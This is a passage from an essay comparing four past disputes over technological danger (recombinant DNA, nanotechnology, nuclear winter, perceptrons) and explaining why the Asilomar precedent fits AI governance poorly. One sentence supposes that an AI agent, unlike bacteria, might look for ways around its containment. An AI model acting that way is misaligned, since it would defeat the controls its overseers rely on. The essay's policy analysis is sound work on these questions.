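| Recombinant DNA | Procedure first, then sound argument | The NIH, as rule-maker and funder | Yes on routine laboratory work; the social questions returned |
| Nanotechnology | Procedure and loss of interest, helped by boundary work | Congress and the science agencies | Yes so far, though nobody has proved assemblers impossible |
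| Nuclear winter | Natural death, then reopening | Governments that stopped funding the research | No; the danger remains plausible and its size uncertain |
| Perceptrons | Consensus, partly for bad reasons, then reopening | ARPA and the leaders of symbolic AI | No |

Of the four disputes, only the biologists' ended largely through tests of the danger. The biologists had time to run those tests because the NIH guidelines let most experiments continue while scientists found out how safe they were. In the other three disputes, funders lost interest before anyone had done the decisive work. A loss of interest is therefore very weak evidence about whether a technology's danger or promise is real.

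### Where the comparison with AI fails

People sometimes propose Asilomar as a model for AI, but the NIH paid for much of the biologists' research, so it could enforce its rules without a new law. No agency has that power over AI companies, because private investors pay for frontier AI. The commercial stakes were also much smaller in 1975. Stanford had applied for a patent on gene cloning, but Berg and his colleagues could still write that the technique had no practical application yet. AI developers already sell products, and their founders and investors spend tens of millions of dollars on elections.

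Biologists' safest tool, a strain of *E. coli* that dies outside the laboratory, has no clear equivalent in AI. Bacteria don't look for ways around their containment, as an AI agent might. The weakened strain is also just as useful for cloning genes as a hardy one, whereas an AI agent is valuable to customers largely because it can act on outside systems. A developer that removes this ability loses much of what it is selling.

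Evidence about AI arrives much faster than evidence about nuclear winter, which nobody can test without burning cities. It also goes out of date faster. The NIH could spend years studying one strain of bacteria and then apply the results to thousands of laboratories that used it, but by the time evaluators have spent a year on an AI model, its developer may have replaced it with one that can do things the old one couldn't.

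In two of the earlier disputes, too, some of the warnings came from developers. Berg was postponing his own experiment, and Drexler wanted people to build the machines he warned about. But Berg's colleagues belonged to a small profession and could stop together, with only some delay to their papers. The AI companies' pauses of 2026 were mostly short, and each company acted alone while its rivals carried on. Hinton's position is unusual even among these developers, because he helped reopen the perceptron dispute, was proved right, and now warns about what followed. His record is a good reason to listen to him on what neural networks may learn to do, but a weaker guide to whether people will be able to control them.

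We also can't infer from these four cases how often warnings about distant dangers come true, because nobody picked them at random. Other cases would give a different impression. In 1974, the year of Berg's letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers called the theory unproven. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases.
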